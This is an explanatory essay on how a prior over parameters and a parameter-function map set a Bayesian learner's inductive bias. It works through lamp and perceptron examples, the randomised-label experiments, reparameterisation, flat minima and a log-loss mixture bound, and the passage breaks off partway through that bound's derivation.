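# How a prior over parameters and a parameter-function map determine what a Bayesian learning machine generalises

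## What has to be explained about learning from limited data

A learning algorithm takes examples of inputs with their correct outputs and produces a function that assigns an output to every possible input. Generalisation is the accuracy of that function on inputs that were not among the examples. The examples alone do not determine this accuracy, because many functions fit them but differ on other inputs. It also depends on which of these functions the algorithm favours. A Bayesian learning machine represents this preference explicitly as a probability distribution over functions, fixed before any data arrive. The designer usually sets this distribution indirectly, by assigning probabilities to the machine's internal numbers, or parameters. The machine's structure determines which function each setting of the parameters produces.

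### Three switches and a lamp

Suppose a lamp is wired to three switches in some unknown way. An input is a setting of the switches, written as three bits, so 100 means the first switch is on and the other two are off. The output, or label, is 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it stays dark. A function assigns a label to each of the 2³ = 8 inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Someone has tried every setting except 101 and 110. The lamp stayed dark at 000, 001, 010 and 011, and lit at 100 and 111.

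A single threshold unit, the simplest building block of a neural network, could learn this task. Its parameters are four adjustable numbers: a weight for each switch (w₁, w₂, w₃) and an offset b. It outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b is greater than zero, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three bits. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 with an offset of −0.5 give the function "the lamp follows the first switch", and so do weights of 2, 0.3 and −0.1 with an offset of −1. The parameter-function map takes each parameter setting to the function it computes. In a neural network, the architecture (the arrangement of units and connections) fixes this map.

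Training error is the share of the labelled training examples that a function gets wrong. Test error is the same share on examples held back from training. It estimates the probability of a mistake on a fresh input, which *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls the true risk. The standard theory assumes that training inputs and fresh inputs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution.

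A Bayesian machine starts from a prior P(f), a probability for each function f. The likelihood P(D | f) is the probability of the observed labels D if f is the true function. When nobody misreads the lamp, it equals 1 for a function that matches all six labels and 0 for any other. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

P(f | D) = P(D | f) P(f) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability the machine assigned to the data before seeing them. It is the sum of P(D | f) P(f) over all functions f. To predict the label of 101, the machine adds up the posterior probabilities of the functions that light the lamp for that input.

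### The randomised-label experiment

Statisticians have long been suspicious of machines flexible enough to fit anything, since a perfect fit from such a machine seems to be no evidence that it has learned anything. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how flexible the image classifiers of the time were. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 further images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained each network on the true labels, and then again after replacing each training label with a class drawn at random. Both runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lowers the training error in many small steps, with the same settings. In the runs below, they had also switched off the usual regularisers, such as weight decay, which are meant to discourage overfitting.

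| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

On the true labels, all three networks reached 100% training accuracy. The test accuracies in the last column are at chance, which is 10%, because the random training labels carry no information. On the larger ImageNet dataset, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. The networks also fitted images made of noise, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

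Regularisers turned out to matter less than expected. With weight decay and randomly cropped training images the small Inception network rose from 85.75% to 89.05% on the test images. The gain on ImageNet was larger, from 59.80% to 77.84% with the full set of regularisers, but a network with dropout and weight decay still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. (AlexNet with weight decay was an exception: it failed to fit the random labels on CIFAR-10.)

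The experiment with random labels is evidence against the idea that SGD reaches only a small and well-behaved part of what a network can express. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, if the reachable part were small, the training error on random labels would have been high, and it was not.

Fitting random labels shows that a network can express useless functions. The puzzle people usually draw from this finding also requires that the network can express functions that match the *true* training labels and are useless elsewhere, which the finding does not directly show. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, fills this gap by training a network on the whole MNIST collection of handwritten digits, with true labels on the training images and random labels on the test images. Often the network fits all the labels. When it does, the function it computes fits the original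 training set perfectly but is no better than guessing on the test set. Only the training procedure keeps ordinary training on the original training set from ending at such a function.

A theorem by Zhang and colleagues makes the same flexibility plausible. For any n distinct inputs of d numbers each, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can produce every possible labelling. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each as in the experiment, that is 122,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the networks in the table had. Those networks have different architectures from the one in the theorem, so the comparison is rough.

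The puzzle is why training a large network on natural data usually finds a function that generalises, even though the network can also express a great many functions that fit the training set and fail elsewhere.

### What happens without any preference

How surprising that is depends on how the functions that fit the training set split in their predictions for the unlabelled inputs. In the lamp example, six labels leave two inputs unlabelled. The lamp could be on or off for each, so four functions fit the training set.

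| Function | Label at 101 | Label at 110 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lamp follows the first switch | 1 | 1 |
| First switch on, and either the second off or the third on | 1 | 0 |
| First switch on, and either the second on or the third off | 0 | 1 |
| First switch on, and the other two in the same position | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four functions light the lamp at 101 and two leave it dark, and the same holds at 110. A machine whose prior gives each of the 256 functions probability 1/256 ends with a posterior of 1/4 on each of these four, so it predicts either label with probability 1/2 at both inputs. A seventh label would leave two functions, one for each answer at the last input, so the prediction there would still be 1/2.

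This is a small case of a no-free-lunch theorem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states the counting form for n inputs and k possible labels. After m inputs have labels, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions remain, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each label at any unlabelled input. For the lamp, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 6, so 4 functions remain and 2 of them give each label. The same count applies to non-Bayesian algorithms. Any rule that uses the six labels to guess the label at 101 is right for half of the functions that could have produced those six labels.

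A uniform prior over functions amounts to a separate fair coin toss for each input's label, so the labels already seen give no information about the rest. *Inductive Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the role of the prior with an urn of ten balls, drawn without replacement. If the urn is known to hold five red and five white balls, drawing three reds in a row lowers the chance of a fourth to 2/7. If instead somebody picked a probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and coloured each ball red with that probability, three reds raise the chance of a fourth to 4/5. Under both priors, the first ball has a 50% chance of being red. If each ball was red with a fixed probability of 1/4, independently of the others, the chance stays at 1/4 after any number of reds. The prior over whole sequences determines what a learner infers from the evidence, including the direction in which its estimate moves.

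The number of possibilities is vastly larger for CIFAR-10 than for the lamp. With ten classes and 10,000 test images, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the test set, and their average accuracy is 10%. A labelling chosen uniformly at random would essentially never reach 85.75%.

### Excluding functions and weighting them

To do better than chance, a learner must therefore favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. This preference is called inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ..." Bias is not a criticism here. Mitchell's later textbook, as Yudkowsky reports, describes it as the set of assumptions that, when added to the data, would turn the learner's predictions into logical deductions. In the lamp example, the assumption that exactly one switch matters would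 be enough.

Mitchell's wording covers two different things, and the lamp example shows both. The threshold unit can compute only 104 of the 256 functions. These include the first three functions in the table but not the fourth, because no choice of weights lights the lamp at 100 and 111 while keeping it dark at 101 and 110. If the 104 functions are equally probable, the six labels leave three candidates. Two of them light the lamp at 101 and two light it at 110, so excluding functions is enough to make the lamp more likely to be lit than dark at each input, with probability 2/3.

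If the prior instead excludes none of the four functions in the table, but gives "the lamp follows the first switch" ten times the probability of each of the other three, the posterior is 10/13 for that function and 1/13 for each of the others. The predicted probability of light at 101 is then 11/13 (about 85%). If the lamp does follow the first switch, this machine does better than the threshold unit with its even weights. If the truth is the fourth function, both machines favour the wrong answer and would have done better with no bias.

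Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, define a model's support as the range of datasets to which it gives a marginal likelihood above zero. They use "inductive biases" in a narrower sense than usual, for the relative probabilities that the model gives to datasets within that range. They recommend support wide enough to include pure noise, if noise is at all possible, and relative probabilities that suit the problem. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this weighting a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard restriction that excludes some functions.

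This distinction reconciles the two halves of the randomised-label experiment. Support explains why the networks can fit random labels, and the weighting has to explain why they succeed on natural ones. Wilson and Izmailov backed this reading with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that places its prior directly on functions and contains no neural network. On CIFAR-10, it reached 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy with random labels, and 72.8% and 54.3% with the true labels. The match with the networks is imperfect, since the Gaussian process did not fit the true training labels completely, but it shows that a method can fit noise in full and generalise from real labels without being a neural network. Wilson and Izmailov also estimated marginal likelihoods for a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network as they corrupted more of the labels. Both fell steadily, so the noisy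 datasets had little weight even though they were inside the support.

Skalse says that neural networks favour functions of low complexity, while Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that calling a preference "simplicity" explains why it works.

### When data outweigh the bias

Prior weights matter less with more examples, because the prior odds between two functions stay fixed while the evidence accumulates. Suppose one in ten readings of the lamp is wrong. Each reading that fits one function and contradicts another then multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so two such readings overturn a tenfold prior preference for the second. More examples can overcome a low prior weight only if the function is inside the prior's support. If the true function is the fourth in the table, the threshold unit will be wrong on at least one of the eight inputs, however many examples there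 are.

The number of examples needed depends on the number of functions in the class. If the readings again have no errors, a function with true risk ε fits all N random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). If the class contains |H| functions, the probability that at least one function with a risk of ε or more fits all N examples is at most |H| e^(−εN).

A lamp with 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible inputs. Threshold units can compute fewer than 2⁴⁰⁰ functions of 20 bits. By this formula, about 2,800 examples are enough to be 95% certain that every threshold function still fitting the data has a risk below 10%, provided that the true function is among them. The prior over those functions then hardly matters, although the learner has seen under 0.3% of the inputs. For the class of all functions of 20 bits, the formula gives some 7.3 million examples, nearly seven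 times the number of inputs, and by then there is almost nothing left to predict.

Classical statistical learning theory extends this reasoning to infinite classes by replacing the number of functions with a measure of capacity. For two labels, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every labelling. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a finite capacity is exactly what guarantees that, with enough data, training error is close to true risk for every function in the class at once, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Wilson uses a version of the bound that includes a prior. In this version, the penalty for a function h is log 1/P(h) divided by the number of examples, so any fixed preference among functions has less effect as data come in.

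The networks in the table could fit essentially any labels on 50,000 images, and for a class that flexible, 50,000 examples are not enough for the guarantee to be useful. Skalse confines the puzzle to training sets that are small relative to what the machine can express, since the classical theory already accounts for the limit of unlimited data. Skalse compares a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points, which one would expect to predict badly, with a network of 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 digits, which predicts well.

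The two models in that comparison have nearly the same number of parameters, so parameter count cannot explain the difference between them. A polynomial can also avoid this failure. Wilson fitted one of degree 150 with a penalty that grows steeply with the power of each term, and it gave reasonable curves on structured data even though it could still pass through pure noise.

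## How a parameter prior and a parameter-function map make a prior over functions

Two machines with the same number of parameters can favour very different functions, even if the designer draws every parameter from the same normal distribution. The parameter-function map can map far more parameter settings to some functions than to others.

### The definition of P(f)

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, write the parameter-function map as M. Let M⁻¹(f) stand for the set of all settings θ that produce the function f, and let p(θ) be the parameter prior. Then

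P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

where the bracket is 1 if θ produces f and 0 if it does not. P(f) is therefore the prior probability of the whole set M⁻¹(f). Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, read the same integral as an experiment: draw the parameters at random from the prior, and P(f) is the probability that the resulting network computes f. For a small enough machine, anyone can estimate P(f) by drawing many settings and counting how often each function turns up.

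If no parameter setting produces f, then P(f) = 0 and f is outside the support of the prior over functions. P(f) is the volume of M⁻¹(f) weighted by the parameter prior, so a large M⁻¹(f) can still give a small P(f) if it lies where the parameter prior has little mass.

If the outputs are real numbers, a single function usually has probability zero, just as a normally distributed variable has probability zero of being exactly 1. The definition then applies to sets of functions, such as all straight lines with slopes between 0.9 and 1.1. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, define the probability of a set as the prior probability that the parameters produce a function in that set.

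### A perceptron with two inputs

The smallest useful example is the threshold unit from the lamp problem, with two switches and no offset. This unit, a perceptron, outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero. Suppose the two weights are independent and have the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero, such as a normal distribution with mean zero.

The label at input 10 depends only on the sign of w₁, and the label at 01 only on the sign of w₂. The label at 11 depends on the sign of w₁ + w₂, and the label at 00 is always 0. Each of the four combinations of signs for w₁ and w₂ has probability 1/4. If the signs agree, the sum has the same sign. If they differ, the sum has the sign of the weight with the larger absolute value, which is equally likely to be either weight.

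| Weights | Label at 01 | Label at 10 | Label at 11 | Function | P(f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | Constant 0 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | x₁ OR x₂ | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, sum positive | 0 | 1 | 1 | x₁ | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, sum negative | 0 | 1 | 0 | x₁ and not x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₁ negative, w₂ positive, sum positive | 1 | 0 | 1 | x₂ | 1/8 |
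| w₁ negative, w₂ positive, sum negative | 1 | 0 | 0 | x₂ and not x₁ | 1/8 |

The other ten of the 16 functions of two bits have zero prior probability. Eight of them assign label 1 to input 00, which this machine cannot do. The remaining two are AND, which would need two non-positive weights with a positive sum, and XOR, which would need two positive weights with a non-positive sum. With an offset, the unit could compute AND (for example, with weights of 1 and 1 and an offset of −1.5), but still not XOR.

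The designer specified only a symmetric distribution for each weight. OR is twice as probable as x₁ because of the shape of the regions into which the map divides the plane of weights. For each number of inputs labelled 1, from zero to three, the probabilities of the functions with that number add up to 1/4. This is the two-input case of a theorem in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019).

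Some changes to the parameter prior do not change P(f). Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes a label, so normal weights with a standard deviation of 100 give the same P(f) as normal weights with a standard deviation of 1. Giving the two weights different standard deviations does change P(f). If both are normal and w₁ has three times the standard deviation of w₂, then |w₁| exceeds |w₂| with probability (2/π) arctan 3, or about 0.80. The probability of x₁ rises from 0.125 to about 0.20 and the probability of "x₁ and not x₂" falls to about 0.05, while constant 0 and OR stay at 1/4.

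### The same predictions from parameters or from functions

If the weights are again identically distributed and the perceptron learns that input 10 has label 1, we can update by working with the weights. The label requires w₁ to be positive, which removes half of the prior mass and leaves the relative probabilities in the other half unchanged. In that remaining half, w₂ is positive half of the time, which makes the sum positive too. When w₂ is negative, the sum is still positive half of the time. The perceptron therefore predicts label 1 at 11 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. At 01 it predicts label 1 with probability 1/2, because w₂ is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

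One can also calculate the predictions from the last column of the table, without the weights. The functions that fit the label are OR, x₁ and "x₁ and not x₂". Their prior probabilities add up to 1/2, which is the marginal likelihood of the label. Dividing each prior probability by this sum gives posterior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. OR and x₁ have label 1 at 11, so the prediction there is 3/4. Only OR has label 1 at 01, so the prediction there is 1/2.

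Before the example, the probability of label 1 was 1/2 at both inputs. The example changed the probability at 11, which shares the weight w₁ with it, but left the probability at 01 unchanged. Under a prior that made the six functions equally probable, the same functions would be consistent with the example, but the probability of label 1 would be 2/3 at 11 and 1/3 at 01.

The two calculations agree for every machine whose likelihood depends on the parameters only through the function. All settings in M⁻¹(f) then have the same likelihood, P(D | f), and it comes out of the integral when one adds up the posterior mass of the set:

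P(f | D) = ∫ over M⁻¹(f) of P(D | θ) p(θ) dθ / P(D) = P(D | f) P(f) / P(D)

This is Bayes' rule over functions, with P(f) as the prior. A prediction is an average over the posterior. Parameter settings that compute the same function make the same prediction, so averaging over settings gives the same answer as averaging over functions. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues state this equality for the posterior mean of a network's output in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023).

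Hron and colleagues state the condition on the likelihood explicitly and note that many popular likelihoods meet it. For real-valued labels, one can assume normal noise around the network's output. For classes, one can convert the outputs into probabilities and use the probability of the observed class. If the noise level is also an unknown parameter, the condition fails as stated, but treating the function and the noise level together as the thing to learn restores it.

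Hron and colleagues also sampled from exact posteriors using a method that makes the equivalence easy to see. They drew weights for a small network from the parameter prior and compared the network's outputs with the training labels. They kept each draw with a probability equal to its likelihood, scaled so that a perfect fit would always be kept. This probability depends on the weights only through the outputs, so two settings that compute the same function are equally likely to be kept. Of two million draws at each width, they kept 3,187 for networks with one unit per hidden layer and 8,596 for networks with 1,000. The low yield, even on a small dataset, shows why this method is impractical for training large networks.

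### Functions that fit equally well keep their odds

Dividing Bayes' rule for a function f by Bayes' rule for another function g removes the marginal likelihood:

P(f | D) / P(g | D) = [P(D | f) / P(D | g)] × [P(f) / P(g)]

If f and g fit the data equally well, the first bracket equals 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. In the perceptron, OR is twice as probable as x₁ both before and after the example. This also holds with noise, because an example on which two functions agree multiplies both their probabilities by the same factor.

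The function prior P(f) is the inductive bias of a Bayesian machine. Mingard and colleagues point out that when the labels are noiseless, the functions that fit the data differ in posterior probability only because they differ in P(f).

The data also don't change the relative probabilities of weight settings that compute the same function. If the posterior probability of OR doubles, so does the probability of every region of weights that computes OR. The posterior over weights is hard to explore because many settings make the same predictions. *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) avoids this problem by approximating the posterior over functions instead, but the space of functions has infinitely many dimensions and the prior on it has no known formula.

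In very wide networks, data can change the distribution over functions while barely changing the distribution over parameters. Hron and colleagues proved, under conditions on the network and its prior, that as the layers grow wider, the posterior over functions approaches a definite limit, while the posterior over the weights approaches the same limit as their prior. There are so many weights that the function can change without any one of them moving noticeably. They warn that little can be concluded from this about the weights of any particular finite network, and that they see no obvious way to define a map from parameters to functions at infinite width. The prior over functions still exists there, as a limit.

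### Straight lines, and why neither ingredient is enough

Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the parameter prior and the parameter-function map together determine a parameterised Bayesian machine's inductive bias. Knowing only one of the two is not enough to determine that bias. For example, a machine might learn straight lines of the form f(x) = ax + b, with the point (1, 1) as its only training example. The lines f(x) = x and f(x) = 1 both pass through that point but disagree everywhere else.

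Suppose a machine computes f(x) = ax + b, with a = θ₁ and b = θ₂, and the parameters are independent and standard normal. The lines f(x) = x and f(x) = 1 have coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1), so by symmetry the prior gives them equal density. Now suppose instead that a = θ₁ and b = θ₂θ₃, with all three parameters independent and standard normal. The machine can still compute every straight line, but b is now close to zero whenever either factor is. The probability that b falls within 0.1 of zero is 0.218, compared with 0.080 when b = θ₂.

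Each exact line has probability zero, so we compare the prior masses of lines whose two coefficients both lie within 0.1 of the target's. For f(x) = x under the new map, this mass is the probability that θ₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which is 0.0484, times the probability that θ₂θ₃ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which is 0.2178. The product is 0.0105. For f(x) = 1, the two factors are 0.0797 and 0.0269, and their product is 0.0021. The first mass is about 4.9 times the second. The same calculation for two further variants gives the last two rows below.

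| Map | Standard deviation of θ₁ | Mass near f(x) = x | Mass near f(x) = 1 | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = θ₁, b = θ₂ | 1 | 0.39% | 0.39% | Even |
| a = θ₁, b = θ₂θ₃ | 1 | 1.05% | 0.21% | 4.9 to 1 for f(x) = x |
| a = θ₂θ₃, b = θ₁ | 1 | 0.21% | 1.05% | 4.9 to 1 for f(x) = 1 |
| a = θ₁, b = θ₂θ₃ | 0.3 | 0.03% | 0.70% | 26 to 1 for f(x) = 1 |

If the slope is the product and the intercept is a single parameter, the preference reverses, although the prior on the three parameters is still standard normal. The preference also reverses if the intercept remains the product but the standard deviation of θ₁ is cut to 0.3, because a slope near 1 is then more than three standard deviations from zero. Predicting which line the machine prefers therefore requires knowing both the prior and the map.

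Both lines fit the example exactly, so seeing it changes these odds only very little, because lines close to the two targets miss the data point by slightly different amounts. The ratio depends on the tolerance. In the second row it grows from 4.9 to about 8.2 if the coefficients must lie within 0.01, since the probability density of a product of two standard normals has a spike at zero. Skalse uses a larger machine built on the same principle, a polynomial with 15 parameters, to argue against singular learning theory.

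### Changing coordinates

The machine in the last row of the table has a different prior, with the standard deviation of θ₁ cut to 0.3. Leaving θ₁ standard normal and changing the map to a = 0.3θ₁ gives the same machine, because every set of lines has the same probability either way.

In general, let ψ = φ(θ) be new coordinates for the parameters, where φ is invertible. The prior for ψ is the distribution of φ(θ) when θ follows the old prior. The new map converts ψ back to θ and then applies M. The settings of ψ that produce f are exactly the images under φ of the settings of θ that produce f, so they have the same total probability. P(f) is therefore unchanged, even though the prior and the map have both changed.

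Users of neural networks make such changes routinely. Hron and colleagues describe two conventions for wide networks. One draws each weight from a normal distribution whose variance is inversely proportional to the layer's width. The other draws each weight from a standard normal distribution and puts the scaling factor in the network's formula. Both conventions give the same prior over functions.

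How much of the bias comes from the prior and how much from the map therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Skalse's claim that the map is the main source of neural networks' generalisation behaviour is about the coordinates and priors in ordinary use. It could still be true and useful, since practitioners change the architecture while leaving the distribution of the weights roughly the same.

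When either the parameter prior or the map is fixed, the choice of the other can still determine P(f). If the map is surjective, meaning that every function under consideration has at least one parameter setting, we can obtain any desired P(f) by choosing one setting for each function and giving it that function's probability. The perceptron's map is surjective onto the six functions in its table, so a prior with nine tenths of its mass at the weights (2, −1) gives x₁ a probability of at least nine tenths. No prior can give AND a positive probability, because no weights produce it. If the weights must be independent and symmetric, the probability of OR is always 1/4.

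If instead the prior is fixed and continuous, so that no single setting has positive probability, a suitable map can still produce the desired prior over functions. For example, a machine with one standard normal parameter θ could compute AND when θ is negative and XOR otherwise. Each function would then have probability 1/2, although the perceptron could compute neither. For other probabilities or more functions, the map can divide the line into intervals with the required probabilities. If the parameter were a fair coin toss, a map could only assign a function to each of the two outcomes, so every function would have probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and none could have probability 1/3.

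These constructions show what is possible in principle, when the prior and the map can be arbitrarily strange. Designers usually work within a fixed family of priors and architectures, where it is hard even to tell what a given choice does. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) attributes this to the many symmetries among the weights and the complicated geometry of the space of functions. The usual remedy is to choose a function prior first, then search for a prior over parameters that produces it. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) targets a Gaussian process and numerically optimises the weight prior until the network's random functions resemble it.

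*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) applies the idea to networks that infer the unknown settings of a scientific simulator. On one benchmark, before any training, normal priors on the weights were badly calibrated at every standard deviation tested, while a tuned prior was almost perfectly calibrated. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) also adjusts the map, by letting the units' activation functions vary. Adjusting the activation functions alone generally did not match the target Gaussian process, but adjusting them together with the weight prior gave much better matches than fixed activation functions did.

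### The most probable setting depends on the coordinates

Changing the coordinates of the parameter space does not change the exact Bayesian prediction, because that prediction is an average over probabilities of sets, but it can change which parameter setting is most probable. The most probable setting is the peak of a probability density, and density is probability per unit of volume, so stretching one part of the space lowers the density there.

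Some machines compute only constant functions. If the constant is c = e^θ and θ has a standard normal prior, the density over θ is highest at θ = 0, which gives c = 1. The same prior written as a density over c is highest at c = 1/e, or about 0.37. Every set of functions has the same probability under both descriptions (for example, c is below 1 with probability one half), but the function with the highest density depends on whether the prior is described in terms of θ or c.

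This matters because ordinary training searches for such a peak. Qiu and colleagues explain that minimising the training loss with weight decay maximises the posterior density of the weights under a normal prior. They used this procedure to fit a curve as a weighted sum of bumps, first in terms of the weights and then in terms of their inverses, with the prior converted correctly. In the original coordinates, the procedure penalised large weights and produced a smooth curve. In the inverted coordinates, it no longer penalised them and the curve was rougher. Some coordinates, such as ψ = (θ − θ₀)³, put the posterior peak at an arbitrary setting θ₀ regardless of the data.

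Qiu and colleagues derive how to find the peak of the density over functions, which avoids the dependence on coordinates. They divide the density of the parameters by a factor that measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. However, swapping two hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, and where the two units have identical weights, the outputs do not respond to certain small changes in the parameters. The factor there is zero and the density is infinite, so the procedure would choose such a setting whatever the data. The factor also depends on which inputs one uses to measure the response.

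Qiu and colleagues used an approximation that removes the infinities and obtained lower errors than ordinary training on seven of eight regression datasets. When they adapted a larger network to CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 96.3% to 96.4%, but calibration error fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. They conclude that the distinction is useful mainly when there is good reason to believe in the prior.

Approximate Bayesian methods can lose the protection that averaging gives. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) shows that common approximations treat parameter settings that compute the same function as if they differed, which breaks the link between uncertainty about the parameters and uncertainty about the function. The paper restores this link with a sampling method that follows the geometry of the parameter space and fits the posterior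 better in its experiments.

### What this means for flat minima

A popular explanation of why neural networks generalise is based on the shape of the training loss as a function of the parameters. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low in a wide region around it, and sharp if small changes to the parameters raise the loss quickly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalise better, partly because one can describe the parameters of a flat minimum with low precision, and a short description suggests little overfitting.

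In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected that flatness is a property of the parameters, while generalisation depends on the function they produce. Their argument uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the function unchanged, but the loss landscape around the new parameters can be very different.

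Parameter settings that compute the same function can differ in the curvature of the loss. One example is a network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = θ₂ max(0, θ₁x), with squared-error loss on the training point (x, y) = (1, 1). The settings (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and fit the point perfectly, but the largest curvature of the loss is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second.

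Dinh and colleagues carried this through for the usual measures of flatness:

- The volume of the connected region where the loss stays within a fixed tolerance of the minimum is infinite for every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling stretches a small region of low loss without limit. If they have equally many, rescaling makes endless separate copies of it, all with the same volume and all connected.
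- The largest curvature can be as high as one likes for the same function, provided that the loss curves at all around the minimum. In deep networks with several weight matrices, rescaling can raise many of the curvatures at once.
- The largest rise in loss within a small fixed distance can also be made high. Shrinking the incoming weights brings the setting close to a point where they are all zero, and there the network computes a constant.

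They did not find a similar failure for a version that uses only random directions, as long as the network kept its standard parameters. That version also failed under weight normalisation, a common change of coordinates that separates a weight vector's length from its direction. More generally, an invertible change of coordinates can make a chosen minimum flatter or sharper than the others without changing any prediction.

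None of this affects the function prior. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same set M⁻¹(f), and P(f) includes both. The infinite volume is not a problem either, because P(f) weights volume by the prior, so the total is at most 1. A standard normal prior has a density about 2 × 10²¹ times lower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), so the far end of the valley contributes almost nothing to P(f). A measure of flatness that leaves out the prior lacks this weighting because it uses only the map.

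When the minimum is a simple bowl, the posterior mass around it is roughly proportional to the prior density there divided by the square root of the product of the curvatures. A change of coordinates multiplies the density and the square root by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the earlier example of constant functions, with c = e^θ, suppose the loss is half the squared distance of c from 2. At the minimum, the curvature is 1 and the prior density is 0.157 in terms of c, while in terms of θ they are 4 and 0.314. Dividing the density by the square root of the curvature gives 0.157 in both cases. The formula does not work for the valleys in ReLU networks, where some of the curvatures are zero.

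Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show how to make flatness independent of the choice of coordinates without using a prior. Any measure of curvature assumes a rule for measuring distance between parameter settings, though people usually leave it unstated. If this rule is made explicit and converted along with everything else when the coordinates change, flatness stays the same. They leave rescaling within a fixed parameter space for later work, and their method does not settle which distance rule to use. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) credits Jang and colleagues with a 2022 measure that is also unaffected by rescaling in ReLU networks.

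A repaired measure may still not predict generalisation. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that flatness provably implies generalisation for two-layer ReLU networks in some settings. In other settings, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and algorithms that seek flatness sometimes find networks that generalise badly and sometimes find ones that generalise well. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that some functions have sharper minima than others, so a sharp minimum need not be a bad solution.

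None of this shows that the observed link between flatness and generalisation is an accident. Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima that generalise well in practice tend to be flatter. Qiu and colleagues doubt that the dependence on coordinates does much practical harm, because nobody changes coordinates during training and the field has developed its methods around the standard ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which one network's test error ranged from a few per cent to nearly 100% and correlated closely with a robust measure of flatness. But Valle Pérez and colleagues object that flatness does not answer the main question, which is why the regions of parameter space that produce different functions differ so much in size.

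## How prior mass near the target limits prediction error

If a function predicts well, its prior probability limits how badly a Bayesian machine can predict. This limit follows from one inequality that holds regardless of where the data came from.

### The mixture bound

Log loss measures the error of probabilistic predictions. If a predictor gives probability p to the label that occurs, its loss on that example is log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is zero if p is 1, one bit if p is 1/2, and about 3.3 bits if p is 1/10. The marginal likelihood P(D) is the product of the probabilities the machine gives to each label after updating on the earlier ones, so the machine's total loss on the data is log₂(1/P(D)) bits.

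Since P(D) is also the sum of P(D | g) P(g) over all functions g, and no term is negative, it is at least as large as the term for any one function f:

P(D) ≥ P(D | f) P(f)

log₂ 1/P(D) ≤ log₂ 1/P(D | f) + log₂ 1/P(f)

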